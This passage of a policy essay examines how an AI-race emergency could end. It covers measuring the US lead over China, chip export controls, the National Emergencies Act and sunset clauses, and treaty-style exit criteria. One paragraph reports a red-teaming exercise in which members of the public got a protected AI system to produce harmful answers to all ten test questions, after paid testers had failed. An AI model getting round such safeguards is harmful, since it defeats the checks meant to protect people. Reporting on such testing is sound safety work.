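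An official could therefore truthfully describe the American lead as four months, seven months or two years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how to measure the lead as an open research question. The right measure depends partly on what the lead is for. If the leader wants to stop work on new models for a while, the gap between models matters most. If it wants to run enough AI systems to defend its computer networks, the gap in computing power matters more.

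### Spending the lead

The best argument that a secure lead would end the emergency is that it gives the leader time for safety work. A country that is barely ahead may feel that it can't stop to test its systems, whereas one that is months ahead can fix their faults, improve security or build defenses before its rival catches up. The leader would then lose its main excuse for skipping this work.

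Aschenbrenner's argument implies that a leader that might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion needs a lead of at least six months at that point. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes that a country leaving such an agreement give four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months. The notice period is meant to let the members stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired enough chips to compete. Both thresholds are based on how long a specific task takes.

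Parrack (2026) makes a fuller case in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, but doesn't ask for a particular number of months. He wants American companies to develop new models more slowly than they could while continuing to deploy AI. He argues that this may sacrifice little, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. He also thinks the United States can accept a short delay because its real advantage, a lead of about nine to one in computing power, would outlast it.

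Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. At that speed, it would gain 0.9 months on its rival for every month it worked, so it could make up for a six-month pause in about seven months.

The lead of a company with this advantage should already be growing by almost a month every month, but Epoch's measurements show no such trend. Chinese companies have probably made up much of the difference by copying American models and using their chips more efficiently. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, so this may change. But he warns that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can reach the frontier overnight by stealing or copying. He sees this as a reason to slow down, since companies need time to improve their security.

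Pausing for safety work shrinks a leader's lead. If the United States were seven months ahead and paused for six, it would end the pause one month ahead. That is fine if the safety work is finished, but the next generation of systems might need another six months of it. A secure lead can therefore end an emergency for good only if the safety work also applies to later systems, or if the leader can rebuild its lead as quickly as Parrack hopes.

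A secure lead also wouldn't end the emergency for the country that is behind, and might deepen it. China could use the same reasoning to say that it needs a six-month lead, and the two countries can't both have one. China would have somewhat less to fear if the United States visibly used its lead to work on safety rather than weapons.

### Widening the lead with chip controls

If the lead is too short, a government can try to lengthen it by slowing its rival. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a remote-access rule affecting Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips abroad. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the government and American AI companies acted that month against all three of China's main sources of help: smuggled chips, rented chips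 and the outputs of American models.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models might now trail by up to nine months. Parekh expects the lead to grow from between three and six months to nine. Both are forecasts made within weeks of the rule.

A chip shortage that made Chinese companies release models less often would by itself lengthen the lead. If China had only one leading developer and it went from releasing a model every six months to every twelve, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add three months to the average gap on Epoch's method, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

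Export controls might become more effective as training runs grow. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, along with more energy and more complicated engineering. But Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese companies were developing models that needed much less computing power and memory. DeepSeek, for example, had designed a less compute-intensive way for a model to relate different parts of a text to one another.

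A lead that depends on export controls can also disappear when the policy changes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still treated as an open question whether Washington would enforce its controls strictly or bargain with them.

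The emergency can end before the export controls do. Export controls are an ordinary part of trade law, and a government can keep them for decades without claiming an emergency. A secure lead should end the permissions that were justified by the need for speed, such as an exemption from safety testing.

However, export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide their chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite the controls. Controls that widen the lead can therefore make it harder to measure, and officials who are unsure how long their lead is may not feel secure even when it has grown.

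### Why caution moves the target

Suppose a government needs six months for safety work and its analysts estimate its lead at seven months, give or take three. The true lead could be as short as four months, so a careful official would not yet call it secure. With the same margin of error, the estimated lead would have to be at least nine months to guarantee six.

How much caution is enough? If the analysts mean that they are 90% sure the lead is between four and ten months, and their errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 71% chance that a seven-month lead is long enough. The lead that the government needs depends on how sure it wants to be:

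| Chance that the true lead is at least six months | Estimated lead required |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months |
| 71% | 7 months |
| 95% | 9 months |
| 99% | 10.2 months |
| 99.9% | 11.6 months |

No lead is long enough to give complete certainty. An official who demanded certainty, as General Groves more or less did about the German bomb, would again be seeking the longest possible lead instead of a sufficient one.

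The target can move in other ways too. Say the government chooses the 95% standard and tightens its chip controls, and the lead grows from seven months to nine. Investigators then discover new smuggling routes, so the analysts widen their margin of error from three months to four. The safety team, also more cautious now, asks for eight months instead of six. The government now needs an estimated lead of 12 months, so its shortfall has grown from two months to three even though its lead has grown by two.

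None of this requires anyone to be dishonest. Each adjustment is defensible, and the safety team may be right. But all the caution is about the danger of too short a lead, not the danger of continuing to race, which grows with every extra month of exceptional measures. If officials also added a margin for that danger, it would lower the target.

The government could stop the drift by setting a fixed threshold at the start, with a margin for error included. It would name the purpose, the time that purpose requires, the measure of the lead and the margin, then add the margin to the required time once. In the illustration, it would announce that the lead will count as secure once the estimate has averaged nine months over a year. Averaging matters because one Chinese release can cut the measured lead by months in a day. Analysts outside the agencies that benefit from the emergency would update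 the estimate, but nobody could change the nine-month threshold.

A real drawback of the rule is that the nine could turn out to be wrong. If the smuggling was much worse than anyone knew, the government might relax too soon. But officials who found strong new evidence could still make a new case for exceptional measures, with a new purpose or a new number, and people could judge it on its merits. The officials could not quietly extend the old permission by adding a month here and there. American officials in effect did this after the missile gap vanished, when they replaced one forecast with another for a later year.

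## Do sunset clauses and review rules end emergencies?

Officials who want an emergency to continue can always dispute the measurements used to judge whether a lead is secure. A date is harder to dispute, and a sunset clause makes a power expire on a set date unless someone renews it. OpenAI and Microsoft similarly turned to dates when they gave up on defining AGI. The United States has had an expiry rule for national emergencies since 1976, but in June 2026 it still had at least 47 emergencies in force, including one from 1979.

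### How the National Emergencies Act works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after a Senate inquiry turned up four forgotten emergencies. To declare a new one, a president must send a proclamation to Congress, publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and name the laws whose emergency powers he means to use. But Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*, points out that the Act does not define a national emergency, require any findings or provide for review by judges. According to Slater, a Senate committee deliberately left out a definition because it thought the laws that grant the powers should set their own conditions. Many of those laws don't, and Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 provisions whose only real requirement is the declaration itself.

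The emergency expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it in the 90 days before the anniversary. He can renew it this way as many times as he likes without anyone else's approval.

Congress also required itself to review emergencies. Every six months, each house is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but neither house held such a vote until 2019. In March 2025, when Democrats wanted to force votes on the emergencies used to justify new tariffs on Canada and Mexico, the House adopted a rule that no remaining day of its session would count as a calendar day for that purpose, so the Act's deadlines could not arrive.

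A president can end an emergency by revoking it or letting it lapse. Under the original Act, Congress could also end one by a simple majority vote in each house, without the president's signature. Gerald Ford signed the Act but called this part "clearly unconstitutional".

### How Congress lost its check

The Supreme Court came to the same view in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. The House of Representatives had used a special power to overrule an immigration judge who let Jagdish Chadha, a student, stay in the country after he overstayed his visa. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. By the same reasoning, Congress could not end emergencies by itself, and in 1985 it amended the Act to require a resolution that the president can veto.

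Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president who wants to keep an emergency going needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. Under the original Act, he needed at least half of one house. In a radio interview carried by KTTZ (2025), Elizabeth Goitein, who studies emergency powers at the Brennan Center for Justice, agreed with Steve Inskeep that the Court had destroyed the check on the president's power but left the power.

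Congress tested its remaining check on emergencies in 2019. Donald Trump had declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall after Congress declined to fund it. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* lists this declaration among the arguable abuses of emergency power by presidents of both parties. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both houses passed another resolution that September, and he vetoed it too. Joe Biden ended the emergency when he became president in January 2021, and Trump reinstated it when he returned to office four years later.

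Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency in May.

### The emergencies still in force

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and January 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly in force in June 2026, and the status of several others is uncertain because no president formally renewed or ended them. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 in February 2021.

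The oldest US national emergency still in force is the one Jimmy Carter declared on November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian militants took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). Trump's renewal in November 2025 took it into its forty-seventh year. Justice Elena Kagan remarked during a Supreme Court argument about reservists' pay that there were 43 national emergencies and that this was "just a sort of feature of modern life", as reported in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*.

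These numbers overstate the problem. Most of these emergencies exist so that the government can freeze foreigners' property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that allows such sanctions only after the president declares an emergency. Sanctions on warlords in Sudan, for example, require a declaration whether or not officials consider the situation an emergency. Outside sanctions, presidents rarely abused these powers before 2019, according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025).

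Presidents have also ended dozens of emergencies. George H. W. Bush revoked the one about Nicaragua in March 1990, weeks after the Sandinista government lost an election, and the one about Panama that April, after American troops had removed its ruler, Manuel Noriega. In both cases events had made the emergency visibly pointless, and the yearly deadline seems to have had little to do with the decision to end it.

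When nothing so obvious happens, renewal is nearly automatic. In 2003 George W. Bush declared an emergency partly to protect a fund for rebuilding Iraq. Barack Obama withdrew that protection in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. In 2018 an emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months before Trump renewed it late, as though it had never lapsed.

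### The energy emergency

No president has declared a legal emergency over the AI race. The nearest thing is the national energy emergency that Trump declared on January 20, 2025. He blamed high energy prices on inadequate supply and infrastructure, and accused hostile foreign actors of exploiting America's reliance on foreign energy. He also predicted that the shortage would soon get much worse because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology".

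Doug Burgum, Trump's choice for interior secretary, had been more explicit at a Senate hearing the week before. MeriTalk quotes him as warning that without more baseload power, from plants that can run around the clock, "we're going to lose the AI arms race to China".

The Energy Department soon began ordering old power plants to stay open. It has a separate emergency power for this, which limits each order to 90 days, but it has also cited Trump's declaration in support. Kranz describes the case of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close on May 31, 2025. On May 23 the department ordered the plant to keep running, citing high summer demand. In August, the day before that order expired, it issued a second one. It said demand would stay high in other seasons too, partly because of the "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI", and that the emergency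 conditions were likely to continue "in subsequent years". A third order kept the plant open into February 2026.

Each order could last only 90 days, but within that time the department had justified its use of the power on grounds that could last for years. Complying with the first order alone cost a net $53 million. By the end of 2025, the department had given similar orders to five other plants.

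The government has also undermined its own remedy. Trump's declaration excluded wind and solar power from its definition of energy. Diamond reports that Trump's hostility to renewable energy contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity in 2025. The coal plants under emergency orders have a combined capacity of a little over 3.5 gigawatts. The two figures are not directly comparable because wind turbines often stand idle, but a government that believed there was a desperate shortage would presumably want both wind and coal power.

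In January 2026 Trump extended the national energy emergency to January 20, 2027. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026) gives as one reason that the country "continues to need a reliable, diversified, and affordable supply of energy", which every country always needs. The notice mentions high prices and an unreliable grid, but it doesn't specify a price or margin of spare capacity at which the emergency would end, although grid operators already track both. It also doesn't tie the end to anything about AI, such as a number of data centers or a lead over China.

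Trump has since put the emergency to wider use. On April 20, 2026, he issued five determinations under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government finance industries the country needs for its defense. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid and Fossil* (2026), they cover coal, oil, natural gas, grid equipment and large energy projects. They affect data centers indirectly, since many new ones are waiting for transformers and power plants. Normally the president would have to find that industry could not supply these things in time without government help, and would need Congress's approval for large sums. Trump waived those requirements. Diamond explains that the only condition for such a waiver is that a national emergency exists, so a declaration that seemed symbolic became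 useful to the government 15 months later.

### What judges have been willing to decide

Environmental groups, consumer advocates and several states have challenged the power plant orders. The Energy Department rejected their requests to reconsider, and by January 2026 several challengers had gone to federal court. They have a reasonable case, because the law behind the orders sets conditions that a judge can compare with the facts. Trump's declaration is much harder to challenge in court. Diamond notes that judges often treat a direct challenge to a national emergency as a political question that courts should not decide.

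The Supreme Court has ruled against presidents in several recent emergency cases, including those over Biden's cancellation of student debt and Trump's worldwide tariffs. But Somin (2026) observes in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* that the justices never decided whether there was an emergency. They ruled on other grounds, such as that the law in question did not authorize the president's actions.

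A court ruling can stop a measure without ending the emergency. After the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026, Trump withdrew them. A month later he renewed the trade emergency he had declared to impose them.

Somin wants judges to examine whether the facts support an emergency, and he and Joshua Braver call for "strong, nondeferential judicial review" (quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Some judges have moved in this direction. A judge Trump appointed blocked his use of the National Guard in Oregon, ruling that his decision was "simply untethered to facts". In an AI race, though, the relevant facts might be secret estimates of a Chinese lab's progress, which judges would be reluctant to second-guess.

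### What happened to the Patriot Act's expiry dates

A president can renew a national emergency alone. But when Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, a surveillance law, six weeks after September 11, it set sixteen sections to expire at the end of 2005 unless both houses passed a new law to keep them.

After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006 and set a new expiry date for the other two. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, section 215, allowed secret orders for business records. Congress set the same expiry date for a 2004 "lone wolf" power to watch foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. It then renewed all three several times, once for only three months.

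In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal privacy board reported the next year that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The three powers lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress restored them only with a ban on bulk collection. They expired in March 2020 after the two houses failed to agree on another renewal in time, but investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier.

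Of the 17 powers that once had an expiry date, 14 became permanent within about four years and three lapsed after more than 15. This record gives little reason to expect a sunset clause to end an emergency by itself. But the dates did help in 2015, when members of Congress who wanted a reform could get it by refusing to renew the remaining three powers, because Snowden had told them and their voters what the government was doing. An expiry date for safety exemptions at AI companies would have the same weakness, since Congress would probably renew the exemptions if it did not know what the companies had done with them.

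### Stronger rules

Several reformers have tried to make renewal harder. The mildest proposal, in American bills such as the ARTICLE ONE Act, would end an emergency after 30 days unless both houses of Congress approved it, and would require approval for later renewals too. It has support from the left and the right. Goitein and Gene Healy of the libertarian Cato Institute both testified at a 2024 hearing on reform, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*. Somin and Braver also favor short expiry periods and approval by Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The bills have generally exempted emergencies that only impose sanctions, so most of the current 47 could continue as before.

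South Africa went further in its 1996 constitution, after the apartheid government had ruled under states of emergency for much of the late 1980s. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote. Any competent court may decide whether the declaration was valid.

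The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed an even steeper rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60%, the next two months 70%, and every extension after that 80%. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to have a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that legislators would not depend on the president for information.

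A Senate vote on the energy emergency shows how much these rules differ. In February 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution to end the emergency by 52 votes to 47. This example assumes that those 52 senators would have voted to keep the emergency, that they would never change their minds, and that the House would always agree with them.

| Rule | Time without approval | Approval needed to continue | How long 52 senators could keep it going |
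|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act today | A year, renewable by the president | None | Indefinitely (34 would do) |
| 30-day bills | 30 days | Majority, repeated each year | Indefinitely |
| South Africa | 21 days | Majority, then 60% | Under four months |
| Ackerman | A week or two | Majority, then 60%, 70% and 80% | Two to three and a half months |

The 30-day rule would have made a great difference to the border emergency, which majorities in both houses opposed in 2019, but none to the energy emergency, because the president's party controlled Congress. Only a rule that requires some opposition votes can restrain a president whose party controls Congress.

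One objection to Ackerman's rule is that after about half a year, 21 senators could end an emergency that the other 79 thought was real. They might do it to embarrass the president or extract a favor, which would be alarming if the country really were months from being overpowered by a rival's AI. Ackerman would answer that his rule is for short emergencies, like the aftermath of a terrorist attack, and that Congress could still pass ordinary laws, by ordinary majorities, about a danger that lasts for years. An AI race that had gone on for several years would very likely lose its emergency status under his rule.

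Strict rules also give governments a reason to avoid them. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" instead of a state of emergency. An ordinary statute let a minister extend it month by month without the Assembly's approval, and it lasted just over two years. In Venezuela, the legislature refused to approve Nicolás Maduro's economic emergency in 2016, but a friendly supreme court upheld it. According to The Fulcrum, he then renewed it repeatedly and ruled by decree.

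An American reform also has to get past the president. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his emergency powers. Overriding the veto would take the same two-thirds majorities that Congress can't muster to end an emergency.

### Who should declare the end?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that no rule could settle whether there is an emergency. Laws presuppose a normal situation, he argued in *Political Theology* (1922), and nobody can list in advance every way normality might break down. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the situation is normal, and that person is the real ruler: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." It follows that the same person decides when the emergency is over.

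Schmitt was right that no lawmaker can foresee every emergency. An American statute from 2015 would have contained little about AI systems that do AI research. But lawmakers who can't predict a danger can still specify who must agree that it continues. In Schmitt's own country, the person using the emergency powers could also decide that the emergency continued. Slater cites testimony that Germany's presidents invoked these powers about 136 times between 1919 and 1925. Parliament had the right to cancel an emergency decree, but when it did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and reissued the decree. Schmitt later joined the Nazi Party, which governed under an emergency decree from 1933 until its defeat.

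Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, argued in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) that democracies sometimes need a temporary concentration of power. His model was the Roman dictator, who was appointed by others and served for at most six months. Among his conditions were that nobody should set up such a regime without specific provisions for ending it, and that the people who hold the power should not be the ones who decide to begin or end it. The National Emergencies Act does not meet the second of these conditions, since the president makes both decisions.

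It is hard to find anyone better to decide whether an emergency should end. In the 1970s, Slater reports, the agencies that relied on emergency powers argued for exemptions from the Act. In an AI race, the companies that know most about the technology would also benefit from emergency exemptions, and the intelligence agencies that watch the rival might get larger budgets while it looked dangerous. Members of Congress gain less from an emergency, but they may prefer not to vote, because a vote to end it could look terrible later.

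People with no stake in the outcome tend to know less. A panel of retired judges would have nothing to gain from prolonging an AI race emergency, but it would depend on others to learn what China's laboratories were doing. Rossiter's rule still seems better, because an outsider can demand evidence from an agency, while a president deciding his own case doesn't have to ask anyone for it.

### Do emergency powers only grow?

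All this assumes that emergency powers tend to outlast the reasons for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch has called the effect of *Chadha* a "one-way ratchet", because power moves from Congress to the president and does not come back. City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, by the former judge Michael McConnell, describes an era of executive power since September 11 that "has only expanded".

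The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that crises generally reduce liberties permanently. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and a later book, *Terror in the Balance*, they point out that if every crisis left Americans with fewer liberties, a country that had been through a civil war and two world wars should have hardly any left. Instead, liberties recovered after each war and in many respects grew. They also question why legislators and judges who can grant powers in a crisis would be unable to withdraw them afterward. When a change does last, they suggest, it may be because the government learned something useful.

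A good deal of evidence supports the view that emergency measures end. Woodrow Wilson gave up most of his wartime powers, defense budgets fell after the Soviet collapse, and the last three of the Patriot Act's temporary powers expired. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos make a related defense of emergency measures in the Yale Journal on Regulation, but only for democracies with active courts, strong checks and clear sunset provisions.

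But Posner and Vermeule mainly discuss liberty in general, and a country can become freer while its government accumulates legal powers that it seldom uses. *Chadha* also provides the kind of mechanism they ask for, because Congress can grant a power by majority vote but needs a two-thirds vote to take it back from a president who wants to keep it. Powers that expire unless Congress renews them have sometimes ended, as the last parts of the Patriot Act did, while emergencies that continue unless Congress acts have lasted for decades.

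### Declaring an AI emergency early

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) warned in October that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. He has in mind officials who would use these powers against dangerous AI, whereas those who want to win the race would use them to speed up AI development. The same powers could serve either purpose, and an official might cite both the danger of AI and the danger of losing the race.

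Officials may not need to declare an emergency. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it had to withdraw the models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. The models were back by July 1, but export-control law is permanent, so no one faces a yearly deadline to defend this use of it.

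Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) raise similar doubts about "kill switches", which would let officials shut down AI systems, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* It remains unclear who would use these switches, what they would turn off, and when that would be justified. A law creating a kill switch would also need to specify who may turn the systems back on.

An emergency that begins before the disaster is especially hard to end. Slate (2023) observes in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* that a government that acts on a forecast and succeeds prevents the event that would have proved it right. A quiet year would therefore be as ambiguous as it was in the war on terror, and under the National Emergencies Act the president could continue the emergency by signing another notice. If renewal required the votes of 60% of both houses, the president would have to persuade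 some of the critics.

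## Can exit criteria be stated in advance?

A deadline or a vote makes officials decide whether an emergency should continue, but it doesn't specify what they should look for. For that they need an exit criterion, a termination condition that a government states publicly before or when it declares the emergency.

### Branwen's challenge

Gwern Branwen has asked supporters of the AI race for something very like exit criteria. In his essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he finds it highly plausible that the United States would reach AGI before China, because only the United States is racing. But he argues that American success would show China that AGI is possible and give it something to copy or steal. China would then start racing in earnest, and the United States would be the only country with AGI for a year, or two at most.

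Branwen lists four things the United States could do with that time. It could use its AGIs to hack Chinese AI programs on a huge scale. It could lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share AGI with China's government, or license it, in the hope of buying China off. Or it could do nothing and enjoy economic growth of more than 10% until the Chinese systems arrived.

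He doesn't accept "ask the AGIs" as a fifth. If Americans refuse to carry out the only plans that would work, an AGI can't help by recommending one. He also asks supporters why they are sure anyone would follow their plan. A writer who wants to win the race and then share AGI with China will not be the one deciding, and the government at the time may prefer an easier stopgap.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a partial answer in October 2024. He proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries, until its adversaries decided they were better off accepting the offer and giving up the competition. This combines Branwen's third option with a threat. It describes an ending, but Amodei didn't explain how the coalition would know that China had given up, or what would happen if China caught up before it accepted.

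Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what the US government should do if it took over AGI development. She thinks a plan to finish first "is not sufficient", and that the project's leaders should work out from the beginning how to use a decisive advantage without using violence, depriving adversaries of their sovereignty or provoking retaliation. Those conditions exclude air strikes and probably large-scale hacking. She admits they may be impossible to meet, in which case she thinks the project should put diplomacy first.

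The research group Convergence Analysis asks everyone in AI governance to make their preferred endings explicit and, "when appropriate, public". It discusses three: a worldwide moratorium on AI beyond some threshold, a single well-controlled AI or agency powerful enough to keep the world safe, and a world in which defensive technology stays ahead of offensive technology. It requires that each one make the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI negligible and be expected to last for hundreds or thousands of years.

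That standard is too strict for ending an emergency, though it may be right for humanity's long-term plans. Convergence Analysis concludes that nuclear deterrence has never met that standard, so if Congress had applied it to nuclear war in the 1970s, Truman's emergency would still be in force.

People have published exit plans for an arms race before. Shortly after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the country use its temporary monopoly on atomic bombs to make all countries except its close military allies disarm, and that an international authority then take over all uranium and every atomic bomb. He accepted that this might require "one or two wars". Albert Einstein rejected preventive war because victory would require a ground invasion with heavy losses and would leave Western Europe in ruins. Because Russell had stated both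 the ending he wanted and the wars it might require, others could judge whether the ending justified them. Branwen wants supporters of an AI race to be equally explicit.

### Finke's four tests

The most detailed study of exit criteria for AI concerns a policy of limiting AI rather than racing to build it. Finke asks when countries that had agreed to such limits should lift them. He imagines that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, while some less capable countries remain outside the agreement. He calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and a condition for ending the whole agreement a "termination condition".

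He judges conditions by four tests. An accurate condition reflects whether the risks of advanced AI have really been dealt with, even if interested parties try to manipulate it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met, and all the signatories can trust the evidence. The condition should also preserve sovereignty, so that a country whose view of AI changes has some way out. It also helps if the condition has precedent in earlier treaties that worked.

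Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on his assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and expect large economic gains from AI. Governments that were less afraid would care more about sovereignty and verifiability.

He then looks for precedents in arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specifies criteria for ending the agreement as a whole. They mainly set out how long the agreement lasts and how a single country can leave.

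Even leaving a treaty has caused disputes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind, and withdrew in 2003, but many other members don't recognize the withdrawal. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date. President Bush said the treaty hindered defenses against terrorists and rogue states, though the United States had signed it with the Soviet Union for other reasons. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice but no reason, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

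These omissions give supporters of a race little excuse for leaving out exit criteria of their own. Countries that ban biological weapons want the ban to last, so they have little need to describe its end. An emergency is supposed to be temporary, so the people who declare it owe others an explanation of how it will end.

Finke rates seven types of condition for an AI agreement. This table puts his tests in order of priority and the most accurate conditions first:

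| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
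| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

No condition rates high on both accuracy and verifiability. The most accurate is progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with things like cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Finke describes an experiment that shows how hard preparedness is to measure. Testers with a strong incentive spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had counted as proof of safety under a treaty, the treaty's limits would have been relaxed too soon.

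People may also game exit conditions. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy a condition regardless of its purpose. If a condition required a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents deliberately. A few staged incidents might be hard to spot, since one database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors.

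Nobody yet knows how to define adequate preparedness, so Finke would put the limits in place first and give the signatories five years to define it. A new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the signatories couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice. About 70% of the international agreements in one sample of 86 require more notice than that.

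Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would have countries set limits first and decide later how to lift them.

It would be risky for a government in a race to copy this by claiming exceptional powers now and promising to define their end within five years. But it could usefully copy the rule in Finke's plan that failure to agree on criteria can end the agreement. That would put pressure on officials who wanted exemptions from safety rules, because the exemptions would lapse if they hadn't published a criterion for ending them within, say, three months.

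### Can a race pass the same tests?

The following table extends Finke's first two tests to the ways a race might end. Finke doesn't rate these himself, so the ratings are only an illustration. An event is accurate if it shows that the threat behind the emergency has gone, and verifiable if outsiders can tell that it has happened.

| Event | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Low | Low |
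| Neutralizing a rival by conquest | Medium | High |
| Neutralizing a rival by sabotage or denial of chips | Low | Low |
| Neutralizing a rival through a verified halt | High | Medium |
| Gaining a secure lead with a fixed threshold | Medium | Medium |

Reaching AGI first rates low on accuracy because the most dangerous months may come afterward, and low on verifiability because experts disagree about what AGI is. A government could make the criterion verifiable by declaring in advance that a certain benchmark score would count as AGI, but that score would be an even less accurate sign of whether China was still a threat.

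Conquest is easy to recognize and would end the rival's program, but it would probably create worse dangers than the one it removed. Sabotage and denial are hard to confirm and don't reliably end the program, because the rival may recover or find another route, possibly in secret. A lead with a fixed threshold is a better criterion. It measures how much time the leader has, but not whether the leader has used that time well, and estimates of the lead can be wrong by months.

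A verified halt is the most accurate exit criterion because it removes the premise that a rival is racing. It is only moderately verifiable for now because researchers are still developing the methods inspectors would need.

Finke can rank accuracy well above verifiability because he assumes that the signatories want to know how dangerous AI is. A government that benefits from an emergency may prefer to find that the danger continues. It could meet the accuracy test with a sensible but vague criterion, such as "when the nation is no longer at risk", and then interpret it as it liked. For emergency powers, verifiability should therefore count for more than it does in his ranking.

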